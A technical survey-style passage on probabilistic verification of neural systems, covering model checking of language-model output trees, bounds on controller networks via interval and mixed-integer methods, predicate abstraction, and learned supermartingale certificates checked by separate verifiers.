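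The chains had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. Building a chain took 485 seconds on average and checking it took 43, so processing 200 prompts one after another would take about 29 hours. Most of the time went into running the network.

For 110 of the 200 prompts, the retained tree contained no chemically valid molecule. In 94 of these cases every finished string was invalid, and in the other 16 no string was finished. The paper's claim that these prompts never produce a valid molecule is stronger than the theorem supports, because valid molecules may well exist among the pruned strings.

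For the other 90 prompts, the finished strings had a mean probability of 0.248, of which 0.084 belonged to valid molecules. About two thirds of the probability on the model's likeliest complete strings was therefore on chemically impossible ones. But pruning left about 0.75 of the probability outside the finished strings, so the theorem bounds the mean probability of a valid molecule only between 0.084 and 0.836. The depth limit explains little of this gap, although Spieker and colleagues attribute most of it to that limit. TRUNCATED averaged only 0.018 over all 200 prompts, and even if all of that came from these 90, it would average 0.04 for them. The rest must have gone to LOW_PROB or INVALID, probably because the model can write so many different molecules that few of them reach a probability of 1 in 10,000.

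### Checking general language models

In 2025, Gross and colleagues applied the same idea to general-purpose language models with up to seven billion parameters. Their tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen value α, but never more than k tokens. The remaining probability goes to an end state, as in the later work. A scoring function labels each text, for example by counting male and female words, and Storm then checks a PCTL formula on the tree.

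One experiment examined five-token continuations of "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral 7B, the probability that a continuation leaned towards male words was 0.0365, and the probability that it leaned towards female words was 0.0030. The tree for the first query had 255,085 states. Extracting it from the network took 6.4 hours, and building and checking it in Storm took another seven. Another experiment gave two Gemma models the opening words of the novel *Lolita* and computed the probability that the next five tokens would closely match the original. The probability was 0.06 for the two-billion-parameter model and 0.33 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

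LLMChecker reports the retained probability without an interval around it. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that a tree of depth L retains at least α^L of the probability, provided the limit of k tokens never cuts a step short. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, that minimum is only 0.33. Mistral's reported 0.0365 is therefore consistent with a true value of up to about 0.7. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the published result does not include it. Comparisons between models have the same weakness, because the difference may lie in what the pruning removed.

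### Large vocabularies and long outputs

A large vocabulary is a manageable problem because the size of the tree depends mostly on how many continuations are likely under the model. The 1% and 70% versions of the planning model had the same 53 tokens, but their chains averaged 934 and 18 states, respectively.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) computed upper and lower bounds for five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens. Their method always extends the unfinished prefix with the highest probability and updates both bounds after each step. They prove that no method that extends one prefix at a time can resolve every prefix above a given probability with fewer runs of the network. When the models completed an email address of at most 16 tokens, the method needed 15 to 26 runs per prompt, and the average gap between the bounds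 was at most 0.043.

Longer and freer text is much harder. On code completions of up to 32 tokens, a model with four billion parameters needed about 1,160 runs per prompt to reach an average gap of 0.247, and about 6,130 to reach 0.153. If that trend continued, a gap of 0.05 would take roughly 300,000 runs per prompt. Harmless text can be especially difficult to certify. In 301 cases where a reasoning model's written reasoning contained a decision to refuse a toxic request, the method could certify only one answer as safe, because a refusal has many possible wordings and each is improbable.

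In deployment, many operators let the model draw only from its most probable tokens. All other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero, so pruning them loses no probability mass. With temperature 0.7 and at most 20 candidate tokens per step, the gap on the code task fell to 0.011 after about 305 runs. The resulting bounds hold only for those settings.

No such setting removes the effect of length, except always taking the most probable token. A tree that loses 0.6% of its probability at each step retains 91% after 16 steps, 55% after 100 and 5% after 500. The number of plausible texts also grows exponentially with length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes a model by its branching factor B, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which gives about B^N plausible texts of length N. Even with B = 1.2, there are about 4 × 10^39 plausible texts of 500 tokens. Useful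 two-sided bounds are therefore feasible for answers of a few dozen tokens, or for longer ones that the prompt almost completely determines, but not for an ordinary page of free text.

Asking a narrower question can extend the range somewhat. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the probability that a model reproduces a given passage from its training data almost word for word. A 50-token passage has more than 10^12 variants with at most two tokens changed, but a model that has memorised the passage concentrates its probability on a few of them. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a search that took about as much computation as 20 samples gave a lower bound of about 0.01, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, but it did not give a useful upper bound.

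Sampling is the practical choice for most long outputs. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) compared search with sampling for estimating when a given event first occurs, looking 3 to 11 steps ahead. The share of the true probability that search found fell quickly as the number of steps grew, while sampling remained accurate, and combining the two worked best.

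## Proving bounds for whole regions of a network's inputs

An analyst cannot run a controller in every state when positions or speeds are continuous. Instead, the analyst can group the states into regions and prove bounds on the network's outputs over each region. A model checker can then work on a finite abstraction whose states are the regions.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes "step-wise" verification, in which the analyst proves something about a single decision and ignores what happens next. For example, the analyst might prove that a network never picks "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead. To bound the probability of a crash during a run, the analyst has to repeat the proof at every step, on whatever region the previous step led to.

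### Bounding the output of a two-neuron network

Suppose the robot's controller reads the distance x to the obstacle, in metres, and has two artificial neurons:

h₁ = relu(x − 1), h₂ = relu(x − 3), y = h₁ − h₂ − 1.

As before, relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. The robot moves fast if y is above 0 and slowly otherwise. The analyst wants to know what the robot does at every distance from 2.5 to 4.5 metres.

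Interval propagation passes this range through the network one layer at a time. The first neuron's output lies between 1.5 and 3.5. For the second, x − 3 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.5. The lower bound on y is therefore 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is 3.5 − 0 − 1 = 2.5. The range for y includes 0, so the analyst cannot tell which action the robot takes.

The true range of y is 0.5 to 1. Interval propagation gives too wide a range because it combines the value of h₁ at 2.5 metres with the value of h₂ at 4.5 metres, which never occur together. Splitting the region reduces the error. The lower bound on y is 0 for each half, which is still inconclusive, but 0.5 for each quarter. The robot therefore moves fast throughout the region.

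A mixed-integer encoding avoids the error without splitting, because it keeps the same x in both neurons. It adds a variable d that can only be 0 or 1 and indicates whether the second neuron is off:

0 ≤ h₂ − (x − 3) ≤ 2d
0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 2(1 − d)

With d = 0, these constraints force h₂ = x − 3, which is possible only when x is at least 3 metres. With d = 1, they force h₂ = 0, which is possible only when x is at most 3 metres. The constant 2 only has to be large enough not to exclude any value that can actually occur. The first neuron is on throughout the region, so it needs no such variable. A solver then minimises y. When d = 1, y equals x − 2, which is smallest at 2.5 metres, where it is 0.5. When d = 0, y is always 1, so the exact minimum is 0.5.

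This precision can take a lot of computation. If n neurons can each be on or off within a region, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, although solvers usually exclude most of them early. A faster method drops d and lets h₂ take any value in the triangle between the two pieces of the relu function and the straight line that joins their ends. This method also gives 0.5 here, but its bounds are usually looser on larger networks.

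### Controllers with faulty actuators

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines bounds of this kind with probabilistic model checking in an algorithm called MOSAIC. The controllers and the physics are both deterministic. The randomness comes from faults. With probability 0.2, the system executes an action twice instead of once.

From one start state, seven steps with two outcomes each give at most 128 different runs, which a computer can easily enumerate. But the start state can lie anywhere in a continuous range, so MOSAIC starts from a box that gives a range for each variable. It splits the box until the network picks a single action throughout each part. To test whether the network picks a given action throughout a part, MOSAIC adds an output layer whose value is negative exactly where the network picks that action, and bounds the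 value with the triangle method. If the upper bound is below 0, the network always picks the action in that part, and if the lower bound is above 0, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the part in half and repeats the test on each half.

For each part, MOSAIC computes one box that contains every state the action can lead to and another for the action executed twice. These become transitions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The result is an MDP whose choices represent which part of the box the real state lies in. The checker assumes the worst choice at every step and counts a box as failed if it contains any failure state. The result is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability for every start state in the original box.

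Bacci and Parker tested the algorithm on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a cart that balances a pole, which has four. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The analysis reached seven steps on both tasks, in about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum's MDP had up to 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. Refinement lowered the bound in many start regions and revealed new regions where it was 0. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Bacci also tried enumerating every state to three decimal places, which took more than five hours for more than six steps.

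### Controllers that choose at random

When a network gives each action a probability, those probabilities vary within a region. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put lower and upper bounds on each action's probability, which turns the abstraction into an interval MDP. The environment is again deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the controller.

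The last layer of such a network gives each action a score, and the probability of an action is e^score divided by the sum of this quantity over all actions. The exponential function does not fit into the mixed-integer encoding. Bacci and Parker instead compute the lowest and highest score of each action and combine the extremes. Suppose the score for moving fast lies between 1 and 2, and the score for moving slowly between 0 and 1. The probability of moving fast is then at most e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5. The true range may be narrower, since the extreme scores may occur in different states. (The paper's formula for the upper bound uses one minus the other actions' lowest scores, apparently a misprint for the lowest scores themselves.)

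If an action's probability range is wider than a chosen limit, the algorithm splits the region. To choose the cut, it runs the network at 1,000 random points and looks for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones. A poor sample can make the cut wasteful, but it can't make the final bounds false, because those come from the optimisation.

The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The number of steps is typically the largest that the method could handle in three hours. The ranges come from different settings for the splitting limit, the shape of the regions, and a shortcut that merges a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

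| Benchmark | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small start region | 20 | 0 | 1–2 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30–111 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29–176 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69–71 |

A sound bound can still be very misleading. For the ball's large start region, the bound was 0.63 with rectangular regions and the merging shortcut, but 0 with octagons, which took only three more minutes to compute. The 0.63 therefore came entirely from the abstraction.

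In the cruise-control task, a car starts 3 to 10 metres behind another and must not run into it. The twelve settings gave upper bounds on the crash probability between 0.031 and 0.62. All of them are valid, so the true probability is at most 0.031, but it could be as low as 0 because the method does not provide a lower bound. At the coarser splitting limit and with merging, changing from rectangles to octagons reduced the bound from 0.62 to 0.12 in about the same time. General polygons, which Bacci and Parker had chosen to fit the network's decision boundary more closely, gave 0.53.

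### Grouping states by predicates

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute both an upper and a lower bound, with no limit on the number of steps. Their state variables are whole numbers within fixed ranges. Their networks always pick the same action in the same state, but the effects of actions are random. When an action has several possible effects without known probabilities, the analysis assumes the worst one.

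The method groups states by predicates, which are linear constraints such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. An earlier version (2022) did not handle probabilities, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised it for requiring the user to supply the predicates. Vinzent and colleagues have since automated that step. The analysis now starts with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from the rest, and adds others as needed.

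To build the abstraction, a program checks each possible abstract transition with a solver for logical constraints. It includes the transition if some concrete state in the group allows the action, the network picks that action there, and the action's random outcomes fall into the transition's target groups. Solvers designed for neural networks make these checks faster. Each action usually has few outcomes, so the probabilities add little computation to building the model.

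The program then computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group. If this is no higher than the required limit, the controller is safe. If it is higher, the program has a counterexample, made up of an abstract start state and a set of paths to unsafe groups whose total probability exceeds the limit. The counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it exists only because the abstraction merged states. This can happen in four ways:

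| | Because of the system's transitions | Because of the network's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A single path | No real run follows the path under any controller | A run could follow the path, but the network picks another action on the way |
| A set of paths | No single start state allows enough of the paths | Each path is possible under the network, but not all from the same start state |

For example, suppose a robot moves one metre per step and its distance to an obstacle is a whole number. One group contains the distances from 3 to 6 metres. An abstract path may enter this group at 6 metres and leave it one step later at 2 metres, which no real run can do. The program rules out such a path by working backwards along it. To be at 2 metres after a step, the robot must be at 3 metres before it, so the program adds the predicate "distance ≤ 3".

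Another path may require the robot to pick "fast" somewhere in the group. The network picks "fast" at 6 metres, but in every run that follows this path, the robot is at 4 metres when it has to choose, and there the network picks "slow". The program adds a predicate that separates the two distances, such as "distance ≤ 4". Repeated splits like this trace the network's decision boundary.

A set of paths can be spurious even if every path in it is real. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and two paths each lead to a crash with probability 0.2, one only from a start at 5 metres and the other only from a start at 6 metres. The abstraction adds the two probabilities to get 0.4, although the risk from either start is only 0.2. Adding the predicate "distance ≤ 5" separates the two starts. The same remedy works whether the system's transitions or the network's choices restrict each path to its start.

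The program collects paths in order of decreasing probability and first runs the checks that do not involve the network, because they need less computation. The check for a common start state under the network tests only one large subset of the paths, so it may reject a genuine counterexample. This leads to an unnecessary refinement but not to a wrong answer. Every refinement separates at least two concrete states that shared a group, and the number of states is finite, so the procedure ends with a correct verdict if it has enough time and memory.

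To obtain bounds instead of a verdict, the program repeats the analysis with different limits, usually in steps of 0.05, and keeps the predicates it has already found. The abstraction provides the upper bound, and confirmed counterexamples provide the lower bound.

### How far predicate abstraction got

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and network. In the tasks, blocks may fall onto a table that can hold only a limited number, a tile in a sliding puzzle may slip into a forbidden position, or a truck with more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Sixteen of the 32 runs finished within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per run.

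| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Finished, with bounds at most 0.05 apart, between 0.17 and 0.41 | 6 |
| Finished, with failure probability of at least 0.95 | 10 |
| Did not finish, with bounds of 0.1 and 1 | 10 |
| Did not finish, with other bounds | 6 |

These probabilities are for the worst start state and the worst possible effects. The lower bound was at least 0.1 in every run, so even the unfinished runs proved that the controller was unsafe by most standards. No upper bound was below 0.19. The method can therefore identify bad controllers, but the experiments included no good ones, so they don't show whether it could prove that a failure probability is below, say, one in a thousand.

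Analysing counterexamples was often the slowest part. It took more than half of the time in six runs, and in eight runs the set of unsafe paths grew to more than 10,000. Networks restricted to the actions available in each state were particularly hard to analyse, and nine of the 13 runs with such networks did not finish.

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only Storm solved any instance. It solved one in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80 seconds. This is a weak baseline because none of the five is designed for neural networks. The comparison did not include a tool such as COOL-MC, which calls the network from outside, although most of these tasks also have too many states for that approach.

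### Building a perception network into the model

The methods so far bound a network that chooses actions. A network that only observes the environment can sometimes be represented exactly in the model. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models two agents with opposing goals who move at the same time in a continuous environment. Each agent's perception network maps the state of the environment to one of finitely many outputs, called percepts. The analysis then computes a strategy for choosing actions.

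If the network uses ReLU neurons, straight lines or flat surfaces separate the regions with different outputs. An algorithm can find these regions exactly by working backwards through the layers. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car in a square car park divided into 16 cells. A network with 14 hidden neurons takes the car's coordinates and outputs the cell it is in. The trained network has 62 polygonal regions instead of the 16 squares a perfect network would have. The model uses these polygons, so it reproduces every mistake the network makes near the edges of a cell.

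The car knows only the reported cell, not its exact position, so the model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. To choose well, the car has to keep a belief, a probability distribution over the positions it might be in. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the value of the best strategy and splits the polygons further where necessary. It took between 33 and 99 seconds for the 16-cell car park, and 22 to 35 minutes for one with 64 cells, four obstacles and a 15-neuron network. It also found strategies for an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of nine small networks.

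The 2022 game was harder to solve, taking 3,825 seconds with two cars and two parking spots even though a linear regression model replaced the neural network. The later *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the games to equilibria over a limited number of steps, for agents whose goals need not be opposed. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) extend them to settings where one agent has full information and the other has only a network's output, as when a vehicle has to anticipate a pedestrian.

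The algorithms for the parking game and the POMDPs optimise a discounted reward, in which later gains and losses count for less, and do not compute the probability of a crash. This can matter for safety, because a car in the parking game that cannot avoid a crash delays it to reduce the penalty. In the 16-cell car park, a collision penalty of 1,000 still allowed a strategy that might hit the obstacle, while a penalty of 5,000 did not. Removing the discount is difficult because the undiscounted problem is undecidable even for POMDPs with finitely many states.

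Exact regions also require simple dynamics. The aircraft study covers only vertical avoidance, because the equations for horizontal avoidance would bend the flat-sided regions into shapes that the algorithm cannot represent. Its networks take three inputs, and the car's network takes two. A network that processes camera images has thousands of inputs, and there is usually no formula that gives the image for each true state, so analysts tend to rely on measured error rates for such networks.

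### What limits scale, and when a wide bound helps

The number of regions, like the number of states, grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 10,000 regions for four variables and a trillion for twelve. The continuous benchmarks described here had at most four variables, and their networks had fewer than 200 hidden neurons.

Over long runs, the error tends to grow with every step. The box around a region's successors usually includes states that the system cannot reach, and the next box has to cover the successors of those states too. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that over-approximation can enlarge regions enough to add transitions that never appear in sampled data. Without a time limit, even a small spurious risk at every step pushes the upper bound on the probability of ever crashing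 to 1.

Whether a wide bound is useful depends on the requirement. For the cruise-control car, a bound of 0.031 is low enough to prove P≤0.05 [F≤7 crash], but 0.62 is not. A bound of 0 for some start states is valuable even if the bound elsewhere is poor, because an operator can restrict the system to those states. However, upper bounds are unsuitable for ranking controllers, because the controller with the higher bound may just have been harder to analyse.

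A short horizon can limit the usefulness of a good bound more than the bound's width does. Suppose the car were always back in the verified start region after seven steps. The bound of 0.031 would then guarantee only a probability of 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 0.04, of driving 700 steps without a crash. A useful guarantee for long runs needs either a much smaller bound per step or a proof that does not follow the run step by step.

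## Learned guesses that a separate checker proves

A bound computed step by step along a run usually gets worse as the run gets longer. A single function of the state can instead bound the probability for runs of any length. Such a function is hard to find, but checking one takes only a one-step calculation at each state. A neural network can therefore propose the function, and a separate program can check it.

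The learner proposes a function and the checker tries to prove that it is valid, much as a network proposed a bound for the slow robot and the robot's equation confirmed it. The learner can use any training method and doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker accepts only what it can prove. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, such as a state where the proposal fails, and the learner tries again. A bad proposal wastes time, but a false result can be accepted only if the checker, or its model of the system, is wrong. A rejection proves nothing about the system, since a safe controller may stay uncertified just because the learner never found a suitable function.

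### Supermartingale certificates

Suppose a counter starts at 1. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.25 and falls by 1 with probability 0.75. The run ends safely at 0 and fails at 4. Let V(x) = 3^x. From position x, the expected value of V after one step is

0.25 × 3^(x+1) + 0.75 × 3^(x−1) = 0.75 × 3^x + 0.25 × 3^x = 3^x.

V is never negative, and its expected value never rises along a run. A function with these two properties is a supermartingale certificate, and Ville's inequality turns it into a bound on a probability:

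P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(start) / λ.

To prove this, we stop each run when V first reaches λ. The expected value of V still does not rise, so after n steps it is at most V(start). V is at least λ on the stopped runs and at least 0 on the others, so λ times the probability of reaching λ within n steps is at most V(start). This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit.

For the counter, V is 3 at the start and 81 at position 4, so the probability of failure is at most 3/81 = 1/27, or about 0.037. The exact value is 0.025. The bound is loose because V equals 1 at position 0, where the run has ended safely. The function 3^x − 1 passes the same test, equals 0 there, and gives the exact value, 2/80 = 0.025. A poorly chosen certificate gives a looser bound, but still a valid one.

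Many tasks require a system to reach a target and avoid danger on the way. For these, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, describe the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
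2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε. This must hold in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least p. By Ville's inequality with λ = 1/(1 − p), the probability that V reaches the unsafe level before the system reaches the target is at most 1 − p. V starts at 1 or less and decreases by at least ε per step on average until one of these events happens, so the expected number of steps before then is at most 1/ε, and the probability that neither ever happens is 0.

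The function 3^x fails the fourth condition because its expected value stays constant. But 2.9^(x−1) meets all four. It equals 1 at the start, its expected value falls by at least 0.016 per step, and it reaches 24.4 at position 4. This proves that the counter gets to 0 safely with probability at least 0.959; the true probability is 0.975.

Two older kinds of certificate each cover half of the task. A stochastic barrier function bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state, while a ranking supermartingale proves that the system reaches its target with probability 1. Researchers first used ranking supermartingales to prove that programs with random choices terminate.

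### Training and checking a neural certificate

Engineers used to design certificates by hand or compute them with algebraic methods that handle only polynomial systems. In the learner-verifier framework, the certificate V is a neural network, and the controller is a second one. The framework can train both together, certify an existing controller by training only V, or repair a controller that turns out to be unsafe.

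Training minimises a penalty for breaking the conditions. For an initial state, the penalty is the amount by which V exceeds 1, and for an unsafe state it is the amount by which V falls short of 1/(1 − p). For the fourth condition, the learner samples several random disturbances, averages V over the resulting next states, and penalises any shortfall in the required decrease. The last layer of the network outputs only positive numbers, so the first condition always holds. A low penalty does not prove that the other conditions hold everywhere, because training covers only finitely many states and estimates the averages from samples.

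The checker then covers the state space with a grid fine enough that every state is within distance τ of a grid point. To draw conclusions about the states in between, it uses Lipschitz constants. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its outputs for two inputs at distance d differ by at most L × d.

Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes V by at most L_V τ. It changes the controller's action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, and the value of V there by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1) τ. The checker therefore has to prove, at each relevant grid point, that

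expected V after one step < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

The fourth condition then holds between the grid points too. For the second and third conditions, the checker uses interval propagation to bound V over whole grid cells.

The expected value of V is also hard to compute, because no general formula is known for the expected output of a neural network under random noise. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into cells, bound V over each cell, and combine the results into an upper bound on the expected value, which the checker uses instead of the exact value.

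Grid points that fail the test go back to the learner as new training examples. A failure may only mean that the grid is too coarse, so the checker can also subdivide the cells around the failing point. If the test fails even with τ = 0, a finer grid will not help. The loop is not guaranteed to succeed, and a new round of training can produce a worse candidate than the previous one.

### What the grid costs

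Suppose L_V = 5, L_π = 2 and L_f = 1, so that K = 20, and the expected value of V falls by 0.1 per step. Then τ must be below 0.005. If each state variable has a range of length 2, and distance is the sum of the differences in all variables, the grid needs about 200 points for one variable, 160,000 for two, and 400 billion for four. Subdividing only where necessary can greatly reduce the number of points, but it still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

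The learner therefore also penalises large Lipschitz constants. This can conflict with the certificate's purpose, because a high p requires V to climb far between the initial and the unsafe states, from 1 to 100 for p = 0.99 and from 1 to 1,000 for p = 0.999. If these states are close together, V must be steep. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on reach-avoid supermartingales but works with logarithms, which grow more slowly. For the counter, 3^x rises by 54 between positions 3 and 4, while its natural logarithm rises by only 1.1.

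Certificates avoid the finite models of the previous section, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) suggests that this could avoid the explosion in the number of states. A grid-based checker limits the gain because it still has to examine every cell, though it can do so one cell at a time, without storing transitions between cells or solving equations that link them.

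### Neural proofs and requirements on infinite runs

Abate uses the term "neural proof" for the combination of a proof rule, such as the four conditions above, and a neural network that satisfies it. In the version Abate describes, the checker is a solver for logical formulas over real numbers. It searches the whole state space for a counterexample, which is a state that violates the rule. The solver needs no grid, but it needs an explicit formula for the expected value, which is easy to write only in special cases such as noise with a few possible values. Abate says the field needs, among other things, larger systems, more general requirements and well-maintained software.

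Some recent work uses certificates called Streett supermartingales for requirements on infinite runs, such as "visit the charging station again and again". Given two sets of states, A and B, such a certificate proves that a run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. Its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount in states of A outside B, must not rise in states outside both sets, and may rise in B. If A contains every state and B is the charging station, the expected value must fall everywhere except at the station, so the run keeps returning there.

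*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning already computes something very similar. A value function gives the expected total reward from each state, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Suppose a robot reaches the station in exactly n steps, stays there, and earns a reward of 1 per step at the station. With γ = 0.9, its value is 10 × 0.9^n. Subtracting this from the maximum of 10 gives 2.71 at three steps from the station, 1.9 at two, 1 at one and 0 on arrival. The result falls at every step, as a certificate must. Abate and colleagues prove that this works for any policy that meets the requirement with probability 1, given suitable rewards and a bound on how long the policy takes.

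They tested the theorem on a slippery 20×20 grid with eight requirements and two policies for each. The eight policies that met their requirement all produced valid certificates, and the other eight did not. PRISM confirmed this split, calculating probabilities of 1 for the first group and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the second. The value functions in this test were exact because the grid is small enough to solve the equations directly. On a continuous system, a neural network would have to approximate them. In the example, the decrease per step is only 0.006 at 50 steps from the station, so an error slightly larger than that could hide it. According to Abate and colleagues, nobody has yet built a data-driven method for certificates of this general kind.

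According to *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) provides certificates that always exist when the requirement holds, for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. These certificates may still be hard to find, but not because the proof rule is too weak.

### When the dynamics are unknown

All these checks use the system's equations and the distribution of its noise. If the equations contain parameters known only to lie within a range, a certificate has to hold for the whole range. For example, 3^x remains a valid certificate for the counter at any rise probability up to 0.25. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) presents algorithms for this problem that convert a model with parameters into an equivalent one without them. The algorithms apply to systems with polynomial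 equations and were tested on random walks.

Without equations, the checker can only try actions and observe what happens. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves that this is not enough to certify that a system reaches its target with probability 1, even for a finite model and a fixed policy. Its example is a state that moves to the target with a small probability q at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The system reaches the target with probability 1, so a ranking supermartingale exists. But until the learner sees the move to the target, its observations are the same as those from a state with no exit, for which no certificate exists. A 95% chance of seeing the move requires about 3,000 samples if q is one in a thousand and about three million if q is one in a million. If q is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is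 enough.

A known lower limit on all nonzero transition probabilities removes this obstacle. The learner can then estimate a model from samples and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate, since this number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. The certificate also holds for the real system if the total error in the estimated probabilities is below 1/B, where B is the largest expected number of steps. This condition can be very strict. For a lower limit of 0.1 and a target five moves away, the proof requires a total error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance to the target.

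The condition may be much stricter than necessary. In tests on seven small models, it held for only four, yet the certificate was valid for all seven. In the most extreme case, a 100-state model, one rare transition raised B to 10,667, so the condition required an error below 0.0001. The actual error was 0.01, but the certificate still fell by at least 0.958 per step. Akshay and colleagues created the "true" models in these tests by slightly changing the learned ones, so the results do not show how many samples a real system would need. Without the true model, an operator could not tell that a certificate was valid when the condition failed.

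### Learning which states to explore first

In an MDP with known probabilities, learning can instead decide which states the checker explores. The algorithm in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the maximum reachability probability for each action in each state. The bounds start at 0 and 1, except in states whose outcome is already known. The algorithm simulates a run, always picking an action with the highest upper bound, then works back along the run, recalculating the bounds from those of the next states. It stops when the two bounds for the initial state are close enough.

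When the algorithm computes the robot's worst-case crash probability, one update for "fast" sets both of that action's bounds to 0.10. The first update for "slow" gives an upper bound of 0.02 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.52. This is above 0.10, so the algorithm keeps trying "slow", and its upper bound falls to 0.28, 0.16 and finally 0.10. The robot's bounds now meet at 0.10, the correct answer.

In a large model, the simulated runs never visit most states. These states keep their initial bounds of 0 and 1, which are certainly true. If the probability of reaching any of them is at most one in ten million, these states widen the final interval by at most that amount.

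If two states form a loop and can lead to each other forever, each state's upper bound of 1 keeps the other's at 1, so neither bound ever falls. The algorithm therefore detects such groups of states during the search and merges each group into a single state.

The table compares the method with the fastest version of PRISM at the time, on the largest instance of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | States | PRISM (s) | Guided search (s) |
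|---|---|---|---|
| Network address assignment | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 3.9 |
| Wireless network | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.4 |
| FireWire protocol | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 7.9 |
| Mars rover | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 2.4 |

On average, the search visited about a thousandth of the states. These times are for a search that moves to the next state with the widest gap between its bounds. When the search instead drew the next state at random, according to the model's probabilities, it took 67 seconds on the rover because it rarely visited some important states. This is a concern for safety analysis, where the failures of interest are often rare.

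*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the 2014 paper, reports that the benefit depends heavily on the model. Some models require almost complete exploration, while others allow speed-ups of several orders of magnitude. The extended version also repairs a faulty proof behind the 2014 paper's second algorithm, which handles models with unknown probabilities. One lemma was false, and its proof applied a statistical bound for independent events to events that were not independent. A wrong proof about the checker is more serious than a wrong guess by the learner because no later step would catch it.

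Optimistic value iteration, which Hartmanns and colleagues recommend, also guesses and checks, but without learning. It calculates lower bounds in the usual way, guesses upper bounds slightly above them, and tests the guess with a few more iterations.

### Carrying a policy from small models to large ones

Many large models are scaled-up versions of small ones, with more participants in a protocol or a longer deadline. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves one or more small versions exactly and records the best action in each state that the best policy can reach. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state variables that ends in an action. The tree applies to versions of any size, and learning it typically takes less than five seconds.

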